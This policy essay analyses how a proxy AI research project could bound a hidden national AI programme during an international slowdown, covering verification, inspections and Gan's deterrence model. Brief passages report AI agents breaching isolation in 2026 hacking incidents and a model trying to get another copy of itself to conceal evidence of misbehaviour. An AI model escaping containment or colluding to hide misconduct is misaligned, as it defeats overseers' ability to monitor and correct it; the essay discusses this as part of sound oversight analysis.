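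Human review could become the main limit on a proxy's speed. Suppose review takes up a tenth of the time in a research project, and AI makes everything else 10 times as fast. The project then becomes 1/(0.1 + 0.9/10), or 5.3 times as fast. A hidden programme that used AI to speed up review by the same factor would be 10 times as fast, or roughly twice as fast as the proxy. If AI made the work 100 times as fast, the proxy would reach only 9.2 times its original speed, and the hidden programme would be about 11 times as fast as the proxy. A shortage of chips for experiments would slow both programmes and narrow the gap. But as AI became better at research, a bound based on supervised research could fall further below what a hidden programme could achieve.

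The operators could allow unsupervised research in strict isolation. They would need a data centre with no outside connection. Inspectors would bring in papers and data on physical media and take out only short test reports, and guards outside would be able to cut the power. This is the only method that would measure the missing effect directly. But isolation can fail. In some of the 2026 hacking incidents that The Indian Express mentions, laboratories' AI agents reached outside systems.

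A proxy would be harder to contain, because its models might be stronger and it would be trying to improve them as fast as possible. Using copies of the same model as guards would not be enough. METR says the incidents OpenAI reported with GPT-5.6 Sol included attempts to make another copy of the model conceal evidence of misbehaviour. Hastings-Woodhouse would let technical staff as well as leaders order an emergency pause, and would require a positive case for safety before each new stage. These rules seem essential for a proxy, but each pause would interrupt the measurement while the hidden programme continued.

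Testing the parts of automated research separately, with people checking the output of each before it is used in the next, would be safer, but the results are hard to combine. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 per cent of attempts to monitor a training run, 35 per cent of attempts to launch one and 25 per cent of attempts to write code for running models. If a project needed to succeed at all three and had one independent attempt at each, it would succeed only 7 per cent of the time. With three independent attempts at each and a reliable way to recognise success, that would rise to 42 per cent. A real system might do better than these estimates if it learned from its mistakes, or worse if it failed to detect them.

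The operators could also gradually reduce human review, from every decision to one in ten, using models they consider safe enough, and then extrapolate to stronger models with no review. This avoids building the most dangerous system, but recent forecasts of AI's effect on research have been poor. According to thezvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial one. METR's best estimate for Anthropic is now about 2 times, with 1.3 to 3 still plausible. Over two years, a speed-up in that range would give the company 2.6 to 6 years of progress at the old rate.

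As a reasonable compromise, the proxy's operators could run isolated, unsupervised trials with older models, measure how much human review slows research, and extrapolate only to the point where the proxy's best model could run research by itself. They would claim no bound beyond that point. IFP, a Washington think tank, wants to set thresholds for risky automated research at AI companies, and a similar threshold could mark where the proxy's bound ends. States would then have an estimate of when a hidden programme might automate its research, but not of how far it could get afterwards.

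### Checking the bound against reality

Nobody outside the hidden programme can test its models, so the operators would need other evidence that the bound was right. A defector might tell them how many chips the programme had and what its models could do. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to be effective. But a defector's information could be months old, and if the programme kept its teams separate, the defector might know about only one part of the work. If AI systems did most of the research, fewer people would be able to defect.

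A cyber operation that no known model could have carried out would suggest that a hidden programme had passed the bound, but the operators would first have to rule out skilled human attackers and secret use of a declared model. Purchases of chips, power equipment or unusual training data are less direct evidence. They could show that a programme was growing, and perhaps what it was working on, but not how good its models were.

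Not seeing any of these signs would be weak evidence that the bound was right. Suppose the parties initially see a 20 per cent chance that a hidden programme has passed the level the proxy gives as its bound. If one has, they have a 30 per cent chance each year of seeing a sign of it. If none has, there is still a 5 per cent chance of a false sign. A sign would raise the probability to

(0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 60 per cent,

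while a year without one would lower it only to

(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.95) = 16 per cent.

Three quiet years would bring the probability down to 9 per cent if each year counted as independent evidence. But a programme that hides well this year will probably hide well next year too. Suppose half of such programmes are careless, with a 55 per cent chance of giving a sign each year, and half are careful, with a 5 per cent chance. The average is still 30 per cent, but three quiet years now leave the probability at 12 per cent, and it never falls below 11 per cent however long the quiet lasts. This is because a careful programme gives signs no more often than false ones appear, so quiet years can't help rule it out. All these numbers are invented.

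If a hidden programme came to light years later, investigators could compare its models with the proxy's prediction for the same date and number of chips. A programme above the bound would be a serious warning that the bound fails too often. If the bound were meant to fail 5 per cent of the time, this result would be 10 times as likely if the true failure rate were 50 per cent. A programme below the bound would be much less informative, because that result would be only 1.9 times as likely at a failure rate of 5 per cent as at 50 per cent. The programmes that inspectors uncover might also be unusually careless and make atypical progress.

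The parties could also test the method without waiting to uncover a hidden programme. A small AI company could keep its newest models secret for a year while a proxy team, with the same number of chips and no inside help, tried to set a bound on what those models could do. An independent tester would then check whether the models stayed within the bound. If the bound held in all ten of ten trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. To show that the rate was below 5 per cent at the same confidence level, the parties would need 59 trials without a failure.

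## Who runs the project and how its results set the pace

Even a bound that passes every trial is useful only if rival governments believe it and have agreed what to do when it rises. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that a shared fear of AI does not settle who keeps the technological lead, who sets the thresholds or who inspects sites linked to the military. A proxy project would raise the same questions. Its host could use the team's discoveries to race, and each government would prefer a result that suited its own position.

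### National, paired and joint projects

The simplest arrangement is for each government to run its own proxy and let nobody else in. Such a proxy could start quickly and help the government plan its defences. But the government could turn the project into a real breakout just by no longer reporting on it. A proxy large enough to give a cautious bound might have 6 to 10 million H100e, several times the 1 million in the median estimate for a hidden programme. A state that feared a rival's secret programme would therefore have to tolerate a larger project in that rival's country.

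The rival would also have little reason to believe the results, especially since earlier American imitation projects aroused suspicion. It might believe a result that went against the host's interests. If Washington wanted to resume development, Beijing could take a report that the proxy had made little progress fairly seriously, but a report of rapid progress would look like an excuse to resume.

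In a paired arrangement, the US and China would each run a proxy of the same size, with the other side's inspectors on site. Either host could still expel the inspectors and carry on, but the other country would know that day and would have a similar project of its own. Pairing also fits the way Plan A would regulate companies. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of Kokotajlo's interview, each country would regulate its own companies while everyone else could check, so there would be no single global regulator.

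Each side could compare the other's result with its own, but this would be a weak check. A state with a hidden programme would have reason to slow its proxy, because a low result would make its rival worry less. If equally equipped teams typically differ in speed by a factor of 1.5, the invented figure used earlier, two honest proxies would differ by more than a factor of three only 5 per cent of the time. A state could therefore run its proxy at half speed without the difference looking unusual. To catch this, inspectors would have to follow the daily work closely enough to notice that good ideas were going untested.

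A joint project would put scientists from both countries, and perhaps from others, in one team at a neutral site. No single government would control the chips, but one might seize them, so the parties could copy the protections that 80,000 Hours describes for Plan A's data centres, such as switches that let a rival disable the chips. A joint project's results would be the most believable, because each government's scientists would have helped produce them.

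Those scientists would also learn every method the team discovered. In an online discussion of the AI Futures Project's plan, one reader wanted Chinese officials and researchers to work permanently in American laboratories, and Americans in Chinese ones. Another pointed out that both governments would then know about any extremely efficient algorithm, and that either could run it without the other finding out. Paired projects have the same problem if the inspectors understand what they see, and the two governments are also the parties best able to hide a large programme.

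| | National | Paired | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could turn it into a breakout | The host, without warning | Either host, by expelling the inspectors | Whoever seizes the site, or any member that secretly copies the methods |
| Who sees the results | The host and anyone it chooses to tell | Both governments | All member governments |
| Why a rival would believe them | Only if they go against the host's interests | Its inspectors watched the work | Its own scientists did the work |

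Paired projects seem the best place to start. They need no new international laboratory, and running two teams gives a first, rough idea of how much luck matters. Governments outside the pair would still have to trust the results, so a slowdown that included many countries would need inspectors from some of the other countries at both sites.

### What inspectors learn besides the result

In early 1963, Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections were needed because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but inspectors could also spy. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests. In an August 2026 article for War on the Rocks, a website on defence and strategy, Mark Daley points out that both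 numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept, rather than the results of a technical calculation.

Daley argues that every gain in assurance may expose strategic information. To check that a training run stayed below a limit, inspectors might ask for chip counts, network traffic and details of the run. From these they could learn how quickly a state can mobilise its compute, where its bottlenecks are and which data centres work for the military. If the parties withhold such details, doubts remain, and domestic opponents of the deal could use them to demand more inspection. Better AI analysis would find more violations in the same records, but it would also extract more secrets, even from records collected years earlier.

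His answer is to design inspections so that the parties can separate the finding on compliance from everything else, and so that the inspected state can check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. He calls this "filterability" and says nobody knows whether it would work against a capable state.

A proxy project might ease the problem a little. A purpose-built site would have no customers, company products or military work, so foreign inspectors could see far more there than in a commercial laboratory. But the result would be sensitive, because it would show how far a million chips can get in three years. Each government could use it to estimate what its rival might be doing and how well its own hidden programme would do. If the proxy passed the declared frontier in the third year, both governments would be more worried and more tempted to cheat.

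The parties couldn't filter out this information, because they set up the proxy to get it. They could make it less precise, for example by announcing only whether the bound was more than a year below the frontier. This would help a potential cheat less with planning, but it would give opponents of the deal more room to claim that the real figure was worse.

Daley also warns that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint. A state that expected a large lead to become permanent would have no reason to accept monitoring that weakened that lead, and a proxy project would not give it one.

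### From a result to a decision

A critic of the AI Futures Project's plan objects that it has no procedure for settling disputes between governments. In one episode of the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning while people use it. Chinese regulators think this is fine and American regulators want to ban it, so the US president phones Xi Jinping, and the two shout, bargain and threaten until they agree on a ban. The critic contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, in which radar can show both sides whether missiles are on their way. With AI, the alarm would come from experts who often disagree. One of the scenario's authors replied that the group had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better design, but considered even a loose arrangement much better than none.

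A proxy could supply part of the missing signal if the parties agreed beforehand what each result would mean. Their rule would compare the proxy's bound on hidden capability with both the declared frontier and the most capable AI that the parties' computer networks, health services and armed forces could withstand in hostile hands. It would also have to allow for response time. If the parties needed three months to get the next test results, two to confirm them, two to negotiate and three to act, a response would take ten months. The pause could then safely continue only while the bound was more than ten months from reaching either level.

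When the bound came closer than that, the first step would be more inspection, which is reversible and could change the estimate a great deal. Suppose the pause is two years old and inspectors cannot rule out a hidden programme of 2.8 million H100e. If that programme began with the deal and got no outside help, it would reach the declared frontier in another six months. If a new search ruled out anything above 1 million H100e, the largest programme still possible would be 1.7 times slower at an elasticity of 0.5, and would need another 26 months instead of six.

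The parties should also strengthen their defences if the bound is approaching what they can withstand. They could repair software flaws, guard model weights more closely and stockpile medical supplies, all of which would be useful even if no hidden programme existed. Good defences would give the parties more extra time under Plan A than under the MIRI draft, because the declared projects would have 200 times as many chips as the hidden programme. They could run a very large number of models almost as good as the hidden programme's best one and use them for defence.

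Letting the declared projects advance should come last, because it adds risk whether or not anyone is cheating. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 10 per cent chance that a hidden programme of the assumed size exists, and a 30 per cent chance of disaster if one does and the declared projects stand still. Waiting then carries a 3 per cent risk. If resuming development would remove that risk but create a new one of 4 per cent, it is better to wait. If an informant's report raised the chance that the programme exists to 40 per cent, waiting would carry a 12 per cent risk, and a limited advance would be better. A proxy's result should not trigger an advance by itself, because it gives no evidence about whether a hidden programme exists.

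Governments would interpret the result according to their own interests. Friedman notes that Plan A attracts China by giving its companies access to algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions the US is most likely to refuse. China would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. While the US was ahead, it would gain more from resuming development, so it might call a borderline result alarming. China would gain from delay and might call the same result reassuring. The parties would therefore need to agree on the thresholds before the first test.

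### The ratchet and false reassurance

A proxy team's success could become the reason to speed up the development that the slowdown was meant to restrain. Suppose the proxy improves and governments respond by raising the ceiling on declared models. Some of the declared projects' new methods then leak, so the operators have to give them to the proxy team. The estimate of what hidden programmes could achieve rises again, and companies that want to advance have a new argument for raising the ceiling.

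The more the declared projects leak, the further they must advance to stay a fixed distance ahead of the bound. If a share q of each declared advance leaks, they must advance by 1/(1 − q) units for every unit of the proxy's own progress. The Plan A co-author estimates leakage of 7 per cent under the strictest regime, so a year's worth of progress by the proxy would require 1.1 years' worth by the declared projects. With the 38 per cent estimated for full transparency, it would require 1.6 years' worth. If a thief also got the weights of the best models, 83.5 per cent would leak, and the declared projects would need about 6 years' worth.

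Some people would deliberately try to get the ceiling raised. Finke expects companies with money at stake to work hard to satisfy any condition for relaxing an agreement, whatever its purpose. Others might work equally hard to keep the agreement in place after AI had become safe to develop. A proxy team could have a bias similar to the companies', since rapid progress would build its members' reputations and justify a larger budget. The parties could keep the team out of decisions about the ceiling, cap each increase, and require separate evidence of a hidden programme before allowing any increase.

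The opposite danger is that the proxy makes too little progress. Governments might then cut inspections or postpone work on defences while a better or luckier hidden team moves ahead. Using the bound repeatedly adds to this risk. If the bound has a 5 per cent chance of being too low at each yearly review, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one such error in ten years is about 40 per cent. If the same mistake carries over from year to year, the chance is lower, but governments could be wrong for years at a time.

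Under a sensible rule, a high result would therefore lead quickly to inspections and better defences, while a low result would allow the pause to continue with at least as many inspections as before. Each result should also expire on a fixed date, so that governments could not rely on an old bound after the proxy had stopped working.

### Why the response window shrinks

Gan's model suggests that even good inspections may not sustain an agreement for long. In his example of two paused countries, compute doubles every six months, so the later a follower starts cheating, the less time it needs to catch up with the leader's frozen models.

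The second part of the model asks whether each country would rather comply. In Gan's example, a country gets 2.5 points if both comply, 3.2 if it advances secretly and nobody answers in time, and 1.0 if both race. A country caught in time ends up in the race. If p is the chance of that, cheating is worth

3.2(1 − p) + 1.0p,

which falls to 2.5 when p is 32 per cent. Monitoring therefore has to give at least a 32 per cent chance of catching a cheat within the response window, the time the rival has to act.

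Gan measures monitoring by m, the average number of times a month that inspectors would find proof of a secret advance if there were one. The chance of at least one finding in a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw), which reaches 32 per cent when mw is 0.383. A shorter window therefore needs more monitoring to reach the same chance. In the example, monitoring takes 27 × m points from each country, and neither will give up more than the 1.5 points it gains by cooperating instead of racing. This limits m to 1.5/27, or 0.0556, so the window must be at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months.

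| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Findings a month needed to deter it | Would both countries pay for this? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 0.0319 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 0.0374 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 0.0445 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 0.0539 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 0.0667 | No |

After month 18.9, the catch-up time falls below 6.89 months, and deterring a secret advance costs more than the agreement is worth to either country. If monitoring cost half as much, a catch-up time of 3.45 months would be enough, and cooperation could last until month 31.8. By then, the planned 36-month pause would be so close to its end that the scheduled restart would come before a cheat could catch up. If monitoring cost twice as much, the agreement could not begin.

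### Which of Gan's numbers are assumptions

The 18.9-month date depends on the lag, catch-up time and elasticity described earlier, and on several other assumptions. Gan chose the points for each outcome, the cost of monitoring and the growth of compute. He also fixed the leader's own window at 12 months and assumed that inspectors never raise a false alarm. If compute doubled every three months instead of six, cooperation would last only until month 10.9. If the leader could expect 55 per cent of the control in a race instead of half, the follower would gain less from cooperating, and cooperation would last only until month 10.8.

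A follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in even less time, 4.4 months. That would make an agreement impossible at the basic monitoring cost, though possible at half that cost.

Deterrence is also a lower standard than safety. At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that cheated anyway would escape detection 68 per cent of the time. Reducing that to 5 per cent at the start of the pause would take about 0.25 findings a month, which is eight times the minimum and more than four times what the parties would be willing to pay for.

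Another crucial assumption is that a country loses its strategic position as soon as its rival overtakes it. In Gan's example, a follower that cheated from the first day would pass the frozen leader after 12 months. The leader would still be the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6, even if it waited for the scheduled restart. Cheating would succeed only if a temporary lead were useful in itself, perhaps for a cyberattack or a political threat.

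The results also change if both countries believe racing is extremely dangerous. In Gan's scenario of fast AI development, a race carries an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe. At that risk, the leader would rather fall behind than restart, so its threat to restart if the other country cheats is not credible. The threat becomes credible after 6.1 months of safety research, but the agreement then lasts only until month 10.4. States that fear AI more could therefore be keener to sign a deal but less able to enforce it.

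### What a proxy might change

Gan's model contains no proxy project, so the effects of one have to be inferred from his formulas. Measuring the speed of the follower's research instead of assuming it might change the dates less than governments hoped. In the model, cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter lengthens its initial catch-up time only from 12 to 13.5 months, while halving the rate at which ideas reach it from the leader lengthens it to 14.9 months. A proxy that tested the effect of leaks might therefore be more informative than one that worked in isolation.

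A proxy would also use up some of each country's gain from cooperating, leaving less for monitoring. If it used up a tenth of that gain, or 0.15 points, the shortest workable window would rise from 6.89 to 7.66 months, and cooperation would end around month 16 instead of month 18.9. To be worthwhile, the proxy would have to lengthen the window or make monitoring use up less of the gain. It could not replace monitoring, because it produces no evidence about whether a country is actually cheating.

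The project could help the parties work out which kind of cheating to fear. Unlike Gan's follower, a hidden team with a fixed stock of chips would need about as long to catch up starting in month 24 as starting on the first day. If two proxies, one with growing compute and one with a fixed stock, confirmed a large difference, the parties would know to concentrate on declared data centres as the pause went on.

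Gan also suggests requiring both countries to do the same amount of safety research. In his example, this makes cooperation safer and therefore more valuable to both, so it lasts until month 25.5 instead of month 18.9. A proxy project's safety work could count towards that requirement, though the models it built would create their own risks.

### How likely a hidden programme is to succeed

People behind *AI 2040* have given several estimates of how a slowdown might fail, but each refers to a different event.

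| Estimate | Event | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | A hidden programme wins | One branch of the scenario, in which China attempts a secret project |
| About 20% | A hidden programme overtakes the deal, or is on course to and forces the parties to respond | Plan A as a whole, one co-author's judgement |
| About 50% | The deal breaks down or seriously weakens | The first ten years of an international slowdown, another co-author's judgement |

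A reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog quotes the passage behind the first estimate. To win, a hidden programme must stay secret and progress fast enough. The second estimate is broader because it includes programmes that inspectors catch before they win. It could also include an American programme, or one larger than the 500,000 H100e in the scenario's branch.

These differences can explain why the second figure is twice the first. If the US and China each had a 50 per cent chance of attempting a secret programme, and each attempt had a 10 per cent chance of winning, the chance of at least one winning would be just under 10 per cent. The other 10 points or so would have to come from larger programmes, or from programmes that were on course to win when somebody found them.

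The 50 per cent estimate includes failures that need no hidden programme, such as a war, a new government or a gradual weakening of inspections. Adding it to the 20 per cent would be wrong, because a hidden programme about to win could itself destroy the deal. If it always did so within the ten years, the chance of either event would be 50 per cent. The chance would be 60 per cent if the two events were independent, and 70 per cent if they never occurred together. The co-author who gave the 20 per cent estimate considers breakdown the bigger risk. If that is right, the parties should not use so much money or goodwill on a proxy that the rest of the deal suffers.

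The scenario concludes from its figure of less than 10 per cent that a secret programme would not be worth attempting. The reader who quoted it disagrees, arguing that slowing America could be a goal in itself, so China would gain by signing the deal and cheating even if its programme never won. This is a good explanation of why China might sign, but it doesn't show what China would gain by cheating, since signing and complying would slow America just as much.

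Whether cheating is worthwhile depends mostly on what happens when it fails. With Gan's points and a 10 per cent chance of success, cheating is worth 1.2 if every failure leads to a race, compared with 2.5 for complying. If failures go unnoticed and the deal continues, cheating is worth 2.57, slightly more than complying. Cheating and complying are worth the same when the chance of being caught is about 5 per cent, ignoring the cost of the programme. So the critics are right that a low chance of victory is not enough to deter a cheat, but even modest inspections could be. A proxy could help estimate the chance of victory, but not the chance of being caught.

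### How a slowdown would end

The parties also have to decide what would end the slowdown if nobody cheats. Finke looked at arms control and environmental treaties, including the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty and the Montreal Protocol, and found that none sets specific conditions for ending the whole treaty. Their exit terms mostly cover a single member that wants to leave. He recommends a fixed period of restraint, with a new organisation that starts work on the first day and later specifies when AI development can safely resume. States could withdraw earlier in extraordinary circumstances.

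A fixed end date for the limits is easy to verify, but AI might still be unsafe on that date. Developers who expected the limits to lapse could also spend the final year preparing to race. A council of experts could judge safety better, though governments might not want to be bound by its opinion. Finke puts accuracy ahead of sovereignty and ease of verification because he assumes that governments willing to sign such an agreement would see AI as a danger comparable to nuclear war in the 1960s.

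Governments should use a proxy's results in this decision only to estimate how much time is left. If the bound stays far below the declared frontier, they can take longer over safety research. If it is rising fast, they have less time, but the research is no nearer completion. An agreement should therefore not raise its limits automatically when the bound reaches a certain level, because a higher bound makes the research more urgent but is not evidence that raising the limits is safe.

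Politics may end a slowdown sooner than technical limits would. Larsen, quoted in Axios' *First look* (2026), wants to spread AI development that might otherwise take one year over perhaps a decade. *Introducing Plan A* notes that the START and New START nuclear treaties lasted a few decades, but the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Plan A's complete pause would last about five years, more than three times as long as cooperation lasts in Gan's main example. To last that long, the pause would need cheaper monitoring, slower compute growth or larger gains from cooperation than he assumes.

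Finke proposes that states give four months' notice before withdrawing early, because builders have completed a frontier data centre in about that time and members would need to stay ahead of an outsider that was building one. In Gan's model, a four-month delay before a state could respond to cheating would raise the catch-up time needed for cooperation from 6.89 to 10.89 months. Interpolation between his figures suggests that cooperation would then end around month 4 instead of month 18.9. An agreement could keep the notice period for ordinary withdrawal but let a state restart at once when inspectors confirm a secret advance. A high result from a proxy project should not count as confirmation, because a government that wanted to leave could then use its own proxy to avoid giving notice.
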